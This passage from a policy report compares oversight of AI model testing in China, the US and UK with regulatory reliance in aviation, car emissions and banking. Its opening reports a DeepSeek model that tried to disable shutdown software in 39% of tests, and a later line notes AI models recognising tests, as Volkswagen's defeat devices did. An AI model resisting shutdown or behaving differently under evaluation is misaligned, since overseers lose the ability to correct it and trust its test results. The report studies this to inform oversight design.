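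This explanation is weaker for open-weight models, which all three developers publish. CAICT can download those without asking, and other Chinese evaluators have criticised them by name. In February 2025 researchers at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, reported significant safety deficiencies in DeepSeek's models (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, 2025). In October 2026 Fangcun Yueqian, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University, tested an updated version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. According to etnet's *機構：DeepSeek新模型安全表現改善，惟仍存失控越權風險* (2026), the model was safer than earlier versions in several respects, but when warned of an imminent shutdown, it tried to disable the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun Yueqian said it had taken no money, free computing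 or internal access from any developer.

These examples make a general ban on naming Chinese models unlikely. According to IT之家's *报告称 2026 年国内大模型均价翻倍，每秒吞吐量也翻倍* (2026), CAICT itself named DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi in an October 2026 report on the speed and price of AI services. It even reported that Chinese services were slower on average than foreign ones, at 78 tokens per second against 113. But a slow service is much less embarrassing than an unsafe model, so the report does not show that CAICT would be equally frank about safety.

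Firms do not always mind publicity about their models' dangers, either. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai announced a two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Unlike a finding that a model's safeguards are weak, that warning also advertises the model's power, as a high hacking score does.

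A more innocent explanation is that the tests were unfinished. The industry consortium MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* left model names out of an early version because it was incomplete and the scores were still changing. CAICT could have given the same reason for its new code tests in 2025. That reason would be harder to give for a programme that began in April 2024 and has published results every quarter.

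CAICT probably withholds models' names more to keep firms cooperating than because it was ordered to protect them, since other Chinese evaluators name models freely. But CAICT's ministry promotes the industry, so the academy has little reason to test how much openness the firms would tolerate. CAICT already runs a database of AI vulnerabilities and has a procedure for outside security researchers to report them. It could handle its own findings similarly, giving the developer of a high-risk model time to fix it and then publishing the model's name.

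## Boeing's 737 MAX and foreign reliance on the American regulator

Aviation regulators have relied on each other's findings for decades, usually with good results. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, other countries relied largely on the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which left much of the checking to Boeing's employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

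### How one country's approval serves others

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is official approval of the design. The manufacturer and its own country's aviation authority agree on which safety rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets them. The manufacturer then produces analyses and test results for the authority to check. Other countries issue their own approval after a shorter review, called validation, which usually concentrates on new features and on differences between their rules and those of the manufacturer's country.

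The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires its members to recognise each other's certificates for individual aircraft if the issuing country meets international minimum standards. Separate agreements between authorities cover design approvals, and the one between the European Union and the United States dates from May 2011. Patrick Ky, then director of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), said in AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) that this agreement had gradually reduced his agency's involvement in projects approved by the FAA.

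The arrangement saves authorities from repeating thousands of tests, which most of them could not do anyway. The FAA in turn relies on EASA's examination of Airbus aircraft, so each authority has a reason to do careful work, but also a reason not to question the other's too closely.

Each country still makes the final decision about its own airlines. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Validation* explains that the FAA's decisions apply only to airlines under its jurisdiction. Other authorities could have examined the MAX more thoroughly in 2017, but had little reason to think they needed to.

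### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

American law lets the FAA delegate checks to qualified people outside the government. At Boeing, these people worked in a special unit. They decided on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design met the rules, while Boeing paid their salaries.

The most detailed technical account is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA commissioned it from specialists at NASA and ten aviation authorities, including the FAA itself. None of the FAA specialists had worked on the MAX's approval. The reviewers found that Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with limited experience.

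The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how the firm would show that it met the rules. The agency delegated more as the project went on. The reviewers pointed out that most authorities delegate work and that doing so does not in itself compromise safety, provided the authority stays involved.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who represented the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with complaints may have been more likely to reply, but Boeing had no reason to exaggerate the problem in its own survey. Boeing's procedures also discouraged these employees from going to the FAA. They had to try to solve a problem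 inside the unit first, and had to give it a summary of any technical conversation with FAA staff.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. It did so more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

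Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser further. Within hours, according to the House committee, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

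The FAA knew something about MCAS, but Boeing's description of it was spread over several documents that went to separate groups of officials, and the certification plans did not mention that MCAS had been extended to low speeds. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for its own staff, then delegated it to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review judged that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

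Foreign authorities could not learn anything from the FAA's finding that the FAA did not know. Some of them knew that MCAS existed, including Brazil's, which covered it in the training it required for MAX pilots. But no one could have learned from the name alone that a single faulty sensor could activate the system repeatedly.

The FAA's approval also relied on assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, which did not hold everywhere. American airlines must hire pilots with at least 1,500 hours of experience, while many other countries let co-pilots start with far fewer. The reviewers found that the assumptions did not account for this difference.

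### How the assumptions produced a pass

Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time the stabiliser would move 1.08 degrees, which a pilot should have been able to overcome. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. Part of that guidance dated back to the 1960s, and the reviewers found no studies to support it. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

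Boeing had its own evidence that four seconds was too short. In a simulator in 2012, before MCAS was redesigned, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". In the final version, a single activation could reach its 2.5-degree limit in just over nine seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the simulator result, but the House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing replied that the rules did not require it to do so.

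The calculation of how often MCAS could fail was also generous. Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", so the chance of one had to be no higher than 1 in 10 million. Its analysis multiplied the chance that the system would fail by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions at the time:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

With this allowance, the system could fail 1,000 times more often than the limit and still pass. The reviewers said this was not a standard industry approach. They could criticise it because the limit was written down and Boeing had to show how it met that limit.

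### Commercial pressure and missing expertise

Boeing had a well-documented commercial motive for playing down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee representing the FAA also agreed.

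Democratic staff wrote the House report, but this evidence comes from Boeing's own minutes and e-mails. Boeing also admitted, in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022.

Other failures had more to do with a lack of knowledge. The FAA had very few specialists in how people interact with machines. It also approved the MAX as a modification of a 1967 design, under a rule that requires a fresh check only of the parts a change affects. The joint review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, but that it did not require them to examine how all the changes worked together. Even Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign of MCAS, told the committee's staff he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

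Without the commercial pressure, the regulator would still have lacked the specialists it needed, and even with more specialists it could have missed the simulator result if Boeing had not disclosed it. The two problems also made each other worse, because an understaffed regulator depends more on what a firm chooses to tell it, and Boeing had a financial reason to say little.

It is harder to show that the FAA was lenient because Boeing is American. The committee blamed regulatory capture and described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including one over lightning protection on the 787. Those cases suggest that Boeing had influence, but showing national favouritism would require comparing them with how the FAA treated Airbus on similar evidence. The FAA had also acted against Boeing before, when it grounded the 787 in January 2013 over battery failures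 that had killed nobody.

### From the first crash to the groundings

Nine days after the Indonesian crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for handling a stabiliser that moved by itself. The order did not name MCAS. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The public did not learn of the estimate until a House hearing a year later.

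During those months, other countries depended on the FAA's judgement of the risk as well as on its original approval. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that these countries had to rely on the manufacturer's home country to act in their interest, and that the home country would apply its own standards of acceptable risk.

Trust broke down within three days of the Ethiopian crash on 10 March 2019:

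| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019, after Canada | November 2020 |

Indonesia suspended 737 MAX flights on the same day as China, and Singapore, Australia and Britain did so on the same day as the EU. On 12 March the FAA still said it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded them the next day, after finding similarities between the two flights that had crashed. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France for analysis rather than to the United States.

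The countries that acted first were right about the danger, but some of them also had an interest in the outcome. Europe is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, and China was developing a rival to the 737. China was the first to ground the MAX and the last in the table to clear it, at a time of trade disputes with the United States, so its timing could reflect caution, rivalry or both.

### Europe's own examination

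According to Wings Magazine, EASA set four conditions for the MAX's return. Investigators had to understand the two accidents well enough, EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes and make them mandatory, EASA had to complete its own extended design review, and crews had to receive adequate training. EASA (2020) reports that about 20 of its experts worked on the aircraft for some 20 months. They also carried out their own flight tests and simulator sessions.

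According to AIAA's *EASA Clears Return of 737 MAX* (2021), Ky said that EASA had worked in "full independence" of Boeing and the FAA. EASA still needed Boeing's data and aircraft, so it was independent in the sense that it chose what to examine and drew its own conclusions.

EASA ultimately required the same physical changes as the FAA, according to Engineering News (2021). Its requirements differed mainly in how pilots should fly the aircraft. For example, EASA let crews switch off a false stall warning that might distract them. Boeing also promised EASA that it would make further safety improvements in later years.

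EASA's review was useful even though its results were similar to the FAA's, because it gave airlines and passengers a reason independent of the FAA to trust the repaired aircraft. The similar results are also evidence that EASA did not use the review to help Airbus, since it cleared the MAX about two months after the FAA and did not insist on a costly redesign first.

Ky told Travel Weekly that EASA would get more involved and make its own assessments of American aircraft, and he mentioned questions about Boeing's new 777X. EASA still relied on the FAA to some extent. Ending that reliance completely would have taken far more staff.

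### The American law of 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can operate the controls without a pilot's command. A manufacturer would now find it much harder to withhold a result like that of the 2012 simulator session.

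To reduce pressure on employees who represent the FAA, the act requires the FAA to approve them individually and penalizes managers who interfere with their work. The act also limits what the FAA may delegate on important new design features until the agency has examined them itself. But Congress kept delegation because the FAA could not quickly hire enough engineers to replace Boeing's unit.

### What ICAO could do

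The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, writes the minimum standards that national authorities must meet. Its auditors check whether each country has suitable laws, enough qualified inspectors and a way to correct safety problems. The auditors do not examine aircraft designs, and ICAO cannot ground an aircraft or order a country to ground one.

ICAO auditors reviewing the United States might have checked whether the FAA had enough staff to supervise Boeing, but they would not have looked for a faulty assumption in the safety documents on MCAS. A good audit result shows that an authority can do competent work, but the authority can still make a serious mistake on a particular aircraft.

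ICAO's rules gave Indonesia and Ethiopia the right to lead the accident investigations, so the manufacturer's home country did not control them. But those rules stopped the FAA from disclosing an investigation's progress or findings without the consent of the country leading it. The joint review found that such restrictions had hampered its own work, even though the FAA had commissioned it. ICAO recommends, but does not require, that countries share safety information more freely.

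### China's C919

Europe's examination of the C919, a Chinese airliner similar in size to the 737, is an example of limited reliance on a foreign regulator. China's aviation authority certified the aircraft in September 2022, and China Eastern Airlines began passenger flights in May 2023. Both the authority and the manufacturer, COMAC, belong to the Chinese state, which treats the C919 as a matter of national prestige.

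An aviation safety agreement between the EU and China has been in force since September 2020, but European airlines can't fly the C919 until EASA has approved it too. COMAC had hoped for approval in 2025. That April, EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, said approval would take another three to six years, which would put the decision between 2028 and 2031.

EASA has far less experience of COMAC than of Boeing, and it would need time to understand an unfamiliar design even if it fully trusted the Chinese authority. The long examination is therefore not evidence that that authority was lenient. Europe also has an interest in the outcome because the C919 competes with Airbus's A320, but Airbus sells many aircraft in China, so European governments have a reason to treat COMAC fairly.

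### What carries over to AI testing

The FAA had the legal power to demand information and still missed the danger of MCAS. CAISI and UK AISI have no such power. Giving it to them would help, but their staff would also need the time and knowledge to request the right documents. A rule like the one Congress passed in 2020 would be useful because it would require firms to disclose a worrying internal test even if nobody asks.

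Late changes are also a problem for both aircraft and AI assessments. Boeing made MCAS more powerful after much of the safety work was done, and an AI developer can change a model or its safeguards between testing and release. A report on a pre-release test is more useful if it identifies the version tested and the developer must disclose any later changes.

EASA could stop trusting the FAA because it had its own engineers and the power to keep the MAX out of European airspace until Boeing cooperated. Few countries have an AI institute that could repeat an American test, and the White House has shown that it can interrupt even Britain's access to new models. A government can ban a closed model and block the developer's service, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Investigators can examine wreckage and flight recorders after a crash, but they may never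 learn that a model helped someone plan an attack.

The biggest difference is that AI has no shared, binding standards. American and European rules for airliners are similar enough that EASA's engineers could check the FAA's work against requirements they knew. The international network of AI institutes sets no pass mark. If CAISI considered GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply chain attacks acceptable and UK AISI did not, neither institute could point to a rule that the other had broken.

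## Volkswagen, Fiat and Europe's national car-approval authorities

European car regulators had a shared, legally binding limit on exhaust emissions, and AI institutes have no equivalent. Volkswagen still obtained approval for diesel cars that met the limit only during testing. American researchers and regulators exposed the fraud in 2015, and the German and Italian authorities then disagreed over whether Fiat had done something similar.

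### How one approval opens every market

Before selling a new model in the European Union, a manufacturer needs a type approval, which certifies that the design meets EU rules. It can apply to the authority of any member state, and every other member state must accept the approval. Gieseke and Gerbrandy (2017) examined this system for the European Parliament in *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*.

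Europe's 28 national car-approval authorities applied the same rules in different ways. Manufacturers could pick the authority with the most flexible reading or the lowest fees, though many chose one for geographical or historical reasons. Manufacturers usually also chose and paid the technical service, the organisation that tests the car for the authority, and the tests often took place in the manufacturer's own laboratory. Authorities hardly ever refused an approval, because a manufacturer that expected a refusal would stop the process first.

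An international AI agency that accepted national institutes' reports would be in a similar position to a country that imports cars. It would rely on tests it had not watched, carried out in a country where the firm might be a major employer. Under the European car system, importing countries had to accept the certificate, and only the authority that had issued it could effectively withdraw it. An AI agency could at least decide how much to believe a report. But if it accepted reports from any institute, developers could look for the most lenient one.

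### How the software recognised a test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health. The European laboratory test followed a fixed driving pattern for about 20 minutes, so software could recognise it. In its notice to Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running among the signals the software used. When the signals matched a test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for NOx.

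EU law already banned such "defeat devices", meaning anything that senses driving conditions and weakens the emission controls in normal use. But a manufacturer could weaken the controls when necessary to protect the engine from damage or keep the car safe. That exception later became central to the dispute over Fiat.

An AI model might recognise a test even if nobody programmed it to, as UK AISI acknowledged when it tested GPT-6 Astra. For cars, a partial remedy is to change the test unpredictably, as the European Commission recommended in January 2017.

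### Why American regulators found it first

In May 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road tests they had done for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. The two Volkswagen diesels they tested emitted up to 35 times the American limit for NOx. The EPA and California's air regulator opened an investigation. Volkswagen said it had found the cause and recalled nearly 500,000 cars, but the California regulator tested the cars again and was still dissatisfied. It threatened to refuse approval for a 2016 model, and by 3 September 2015 Volkswagen had admitted using software to cheat emissions tests.

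American regulators had several advantages over European ones. They borrowed cars from private owners to check that emissions stayed low in use. They also asked Volkswagen to justify how its emission controls worked, which led to the company's admission. European manufacturers did not have to disclose their emission control strategies until April 2016. Congress funded the EPA, and the fees manufacturers paid went to the US Treasury rather than directly to the agency.

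Volkswagen was also a foreign firm, so American regulators had less reason to protect it. But they had also acted against General Motors, which agreed in 1995 to spend about $45 million to settle charges that it had put defeat devices in 470,000 Cadillacs. That case suggests that the American system could catch cheating by domestic firms too, and regulators had learned from it what to look for.

In April 2012 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, reported internally that one diesel car met the emissions limit only between 20 and 30 °C. An official in the Commission's industry department replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating", meaning the manufacturer had tuned the car to the test. The department's leaders later told the inquiry that nobody had informed them, and the Commission took no further action.

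### What the German authority missed

Germany's approval authority, the KBA, is responsible to the transport ministry. Before September 2015, no European approval authority, including the KBA, tested for defeat devices. The KBA and others told the inquiry that they had no method for finding the devices. Experts confirmed that searching all of a car's software would have been impractical. But the law allowed extra tests, and running the usual test with a warm engine or at a different temperature could have revealed suspicious behaviour.

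German officials had reason to know that cars emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. The environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe met the transport ministry about NOx emissions in February 2011. Gieseke and Gerbrandy also concluded that Germany, France, Italy and Luxembourg had evidence of emission controls designed around the test, though their conclusion does not give the date each country obtained it. None of this shows that the KBA knew about Volkswagen's software. According to the inquiry, regulators generally blamed the higher road emissions on an unrealistic test and did not suspect illegal devices.

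Favouritism towards Volkswagen is a weak explanation for why the KBA missed the software, because authorities in countries with no stake in the company missed it too. It more plausibly explains the lack of punishment afterwards. The KBA made Volkswagen recall its cars by threatening to withdraw their approval, but neither Germany nor any other member state had fined a manufacturer by the time the inquiry reported in March 2017.

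Governments also weakened the next test. The EU limit for new diesel cars was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, and the Commission wanted to check it on the road. On 28 October 2015, less than six weeks after the EPA announced its charges, a committee of member states agreed to a temporary allowance of 2.1 times the limit:

80 × 2.1 = 168 milligrams per kilometre

The allowance would later fall to 1.5 times the limit, or 120 milligrams. Part of the allowance covered errors in the portable measuring equipment, but the inquiry found that member states and manufacturers had pushed it higher without technical justification. Eleven governments, including those of Italy, France, Spain and Britain, had opposed stricter figures, and some took a different position in public than in the committee. Carmakers could already meet the 80 milligram limit in real driving with widely available technology.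 This is clearer evidence of industrial policy affecting a test than anything in the KBA's conduct, because the governments had to state their positions in the committee.

### Germany's accusation against Fiat

After the Volkswagen scandal, the KBA tested other makes and accused Fiat Chrysler of using illegal devices. RTÉ lists the models as the Fiat 500X, the Fiat Doblò and the Jeep Renegade. Italy had approved the cars, so Germany could not withdraw their certificates.

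Germany argued that the software made the cars look cleaner in the test than they were on the road, according to EUobserver. The KBA also told the parliamentary inquiry that some emission controls became less effective roughly 20 minutes after the engine started, close to the length of the official test. A manufacturer that claims such a change protects the engine needs to explain why the engine needs protection at that moment.

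Italy replied that it had found no illegal devices. Its transport minister, Graziano Delrio, said the documents it had sent to the Commission showed that the approval process had been carried out correctly, according to Euronews' *Italy in trouble over alleged Fiat Chrysler emission-test cheating* (2017). Fiat Chrysler denied cheating. Delrio's argument was weak, because a car with a defeat device will pass a correctly run test. Manufacturers had a stronger defence in the engine protection exception, and all those that answered the inquiry's questions said they used the law's exceptions.

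Germany asked the Commission to mediate in September 2016. By January, according to ANSA's *Berlin wants 500, Doblò, Jeep-Renegade FCA recalls* (2017), the Commission was complaining that it had repeatedly asked Italy for "convincing responses", and Berlin was calling for recalls. The mediation ended in March without deciding whether the Fiat 500X had an illegal device.

On 17 May 2017 the European Commission opened an infringement procedure against Italy, which can eventually lead to a case at the EU's Court of Justice. Its announcement, *Car emissions*, raised concerns that Italy had done too little about Fiat Chrysler's emission controls. Delrio had asked for a delay, saying that nobody had asked Italy for more information since the mediation ended.

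In May 2018 the Commission sent Italy an additional formal letter, and sent similar letters to Germany, Luxembourg and Britain. It took the next step in the procedure only in December 2021, when it gave Italy two months to respond to its complaint that the country had not penalised the use of banned devices (Euronews, 2021). By then Fiat Chrysler had become part of Stellantis and, according to Agence Europe, Italy had ordered a compulsory recall of the cars concerned. The recall supports Germany's claim that something needed fixing, though Italy could order one without accepting that Fiat Chrysler had deliberately cheated. No later step in the case is apparent.

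### Home bias or different readings of the law?

The law left room for disagreement because it did not define when an engine needed protection, and the Commission published guidance only in January 2017, after the dispute had begun. Cold air can cause soot to clog the system that recirculates exhaust gas, so engineers sometimes have a legitimate reason to use it less. However, no government had asked for clarification before the scandal, and in June 2016 most ministers agreed with the Commission that the exceptions were clear enough.

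By March 2017, no national authority had concluded that any car it had approved itself contained an illegal device, apart from the Volkswagen models already exposed in the United States. The accusation against Fiat came from an authority that had not approved the cars. Home bias would produce this pattern. If Germany and Italy had merely read the law differently, each should have applied its own reading to all manufacturers, including domestic ones.

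The same pattern would appear if authorities disliked admitting their own mistakes. An authority that declares a car illegal has to explain why it approved the car, wherever the manufacturer is based. Because manufacturers so often seek approval at home, this motive is hard to separate from a wish to protect domestic firms. Comparing how the KBA or the Italian ministry treated the foreign and domestic cars it had approved would help.

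In the campaign group Transport & Environment's *‘Dirty 30’ diesel cars mostly approved in carmakers’ home countries*, its director of clean vehicles accused manufacturers of playing at home "with a biased referee". But the fact that most of these cars were approved at home does not by itself show bias. If manufacturers sought approval at home for 80% of all their models, one would expect about 24 of the 30 dirtiest cars to have home approval even if every authority were impartial. A more useful test is whether cars approved at home were dirtier than similar cars approved elsewhere.

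The Dutch authority investigated 30 vehicles and found unusual behaviour in 16, including a possible illegal device in one Volkswagen. Because the Netherlands has no mass-market car brand of its own, this suggests, but does not prove, that national authorities favour domestic carmakers. The Dutch authority may have been more willing to challenge manufacturers, or it may have chosen cars that were more suspicious to begin with.

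Germany had an interest in the accusation because Fiat competes with German manufacturers, and a second scandal abroad would have made Volkswagen look less exceptional. Germany's record was not much better than Italy's. In December 2016 the Commission opened infringement procedures against seven countries, including Germany, over their rules on penalties. The Commission also accused Germany and Britain of withholding technical information gathered in their national investigations.

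The dispute therefore probably had both causes. The vague exception let each authority defend its position, and national interest is the most likely reason Italy gave Fiat so much benefit of the doubt. The case that Germany was biased is weaker, since the Commission shared Germany's main concern and Italy eventually ordered a recall.

### The 2018 reform

In May 2018 the EU replaced the old rules with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which has applied since September 2020. It kept national type approval but added more checks afterwards:

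| | Before the reform | Under the 2018 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on cars already on sale | Up to each member state, often on paper only | A minimum number of tests a year in every member state |
| Testing by the Commission | No duty to test | A duty to test cars at its own expense |
| Withdrawing an approval | In practice, only the authority that gave it | The Commission can also act |
| Fines | National only | The Commission can also fine manufacturers |
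| Oversight of national authorities | None at EU level | Reviews by the Commission, with a public summary |

Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there in the previous year, with a minimum of five. A country with two million registrations would have to test 50 vehicles. At least a fifth of the required tests must cover emissions, or ten in this example. That is a small number, but the Commission called earlier national checks "virtually non-existent" in its question-and-answer page, *New EU type-approval rules for safer and cleaner cars*.

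The Commission can impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*, so the maximum for 100,000 illegal cars would be €3 billion. EUbusiness adds that the Commission can order recalls across the EU and technical services now face regular independent audits. The European Court of Auditors says interested third parties may also test emissions, which gives groups like the one behind the Volkswagen discovery a recognised role.

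If the dispute over Fiat happened today, the Commission could test the car itself instead of mediating between two governments. Manufacturers also have to disclose their emission strategies, much as Boeing now has to give the FAA safety-critical information. The Commission would still have to decide whether a strategy was necessary to protect the engine.

### How far the Commission has used its powers

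The Commission began testing on a small scale before the new rules applied. *Contribution to the EU market surveillance* (Clairotte, Valverde Morales and colleagues, 2018) reports on a pilot study of 15 vehicles. The Joint Research Centre's report of the same title covers 19 more that the Centre tested during 2018.

The Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024) gives the results for 2023. No vehicle failed the standard laboratory or road tests, but one failed a test of whether its emission controls lasted. Some petrol cars emitted high levels of carbon monoxide under heavy load, and one diesel emitted fairly high levels of NOx at high altitude, where it had switched off its exhaust gas recirculation.

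The researchers attributed all the high emissions to strategies that national authorities had checked and, in principle, approved. The exceptions may now work as intended and protect engines in unusual conditions. But the finding also shows that central retesting has limits, because the Commission can measure the emissions itself while their legality may still depend on a national authority's judgement. The German and Italian authorities disagreed about legality.

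The Commission has been slower to use its power to punish. nlfnorm.cz's *EU regulations for the automotive industry* lists a 2022 regulation on how to calculate and collect the fines, which the EU had created four years earlier. There appears to be no public record of the Commission fining a manufacturer under these rules. That could mean manufacturers have behaved better, but the threat of fines remains untested.

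The 2018 regulation required every member state to report by 1 September 2025 on how the system was working, and the Commission was to use the reports for an evaluation due a year later. The journalist Peter Teffer requested the reports under the EU's rules on access to documents, and concluded from the Commission's reply that only three of the 27 member states had reported (Teffer, 2026). The missing reports make it harder for the Commission to tell which national authorities are doing their job, though they don't prove that tests weren't done.

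The Commission also has an interest in the industry it checks. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) calls the car sector a pillar of the EU economy, worth €589.3 billion, and proposes simpler technical requirements and testing procedures, though simpler tests are not necessarily weaker. A central tester has little reason to favour Fiat over Volkswagen, but it may still hesitate to burden European carmakers as a group. The parliamentary inquiry found that the Commission and member states took years to introduce road tests, partly because they wanted to spare the industry after the 2008 financial crisis.

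## Home bias measured in banking, patents and sport

A single dispute, such as the one over Fiat's diesel cars, can't show how common or how large home bias is. Economists have measured it in other fields by comparing two assessors' verdicts on the same bank, invention or ski jump when only one assessor has a local tie to it. Because both judged the same subject, its quality is unlikely to explain a difference between their verdicts. One assessor may still be stricter with everybody, so a study also needs to check how each treats subjects from elsewhere.

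### State and federal bank examiners

Every American bank with a state charter has two supervisors, the state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Under rules that followed a 1994 law, the state and federal supervisors take turns examining most sound banks, with 12 or 18 months between examinations.

Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concerns). The rating covers the bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bad rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums and can count against its applications to open branches or merge.

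*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation as a natural experiment. The calendar determined who examined a bank, so banks could not choose the more lenient supervisor, and federal examiners were no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank was doing badly. The paper compared 45,102 ratings of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal ratings were worse than state ratings by an average of 0.095 points on a five-point scale. Because a bank's rating seldom changes, this gap was about a third of the standard deviation of a single bank's rating over time.

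Changes in ratings show the difference more clearly:

| Change in rating | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrades | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

The gap was widest for management (0.119 points), where examiners have the most discretion, and narrowest for liquidity (0.057 points).

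The gap between state and federal examiners doesn't show which of them were right, since the federal examiners could have been too harsh. But a bank where the gap had been one standard deviation wider was 40% more likely to fall into severe distress, and states with wider gaps had more bank failures. Agarwal and colleagues concede that these patterns do not prove that leniency caused the failures. Still, the patterns make it hard to argue that the state examiners were simply better informed about their local banks.

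The gap was also about 50% wider when local unemployment was one standard deviation higher, probably because state examiners worried about the jobs and loans that would be lost if a bank closed. They were also more lenient towards larger banks. Lack of skill contributed too, since states that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard.

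Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of a job. States where more examiners later moved into finance were less lenient, and the researchers took a later job in finance as a sign of a capable examiner. They counted these moves from CVs on a networking website, which is a rough measure. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that cooling-off periods would remove most of an assessor's leniency.

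The study's main weakness is that the rotation included only banks that had scored 1 or 2 at their last examination, most of them small, so the gap for a large bank in trouble could be quite different. Some banks also tidied up their accounts in the six months before a federal examination, which would hide part of the gap. Federal examiners might have marked banks down because they expected a lenient state examination to follow, which would exaggerate it.

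The study has a conflict of interest. Its data came from the Federal Reserve, one of the stricter supervisors in the comparison, and Lucca worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Agarwal was at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago when the state supervisors' association commented on an early version (CSBS, 2012). This is a reason to check the result against evidence that does not depend on the examiners' own opinions, such as the later bank failures. Other economists still build on the result. *Supervising Failing banks* (2026), for example, takes the state examiners' leniency as given and uses it to study strict supervision in the financial crisis.

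### The European Central Bank takes over from national supervisors

State and federal examiners are all American, so the rotation shows the effect of local ties rather than national ones. Bank supervision in the euro area is a closer parallel to an international agency. National authorities supervised all the area's banks until 4 November 2014, when the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of about 130 of the largest, broadly those with assets of more than €30 billion.

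*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) covers 43 German banks, of which 29 moved to ECB supervision and 14 stayed under the German authorities. Each bank used its own statistical models to estimate the risk of its loans. The model gives each loan a risk weight, and a higher weight means the bank must hold more capital against that loan. Supervisors have to approve the models, so a lenient supervisor can let a bank hold less capital.

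Many German companies borrow from several banks, which allowed the researchers to compare the weights that different banks gave to the same borrower. After the takeover, risk weights at the ECB's banks rose by 7.1 percentage points relative to those at the other banks. For a loan of €100 million, with a minimum capital ratio of 10.5%, the extra capital is:

€100 million × 7.1% × 10.5% ≈ €750,000

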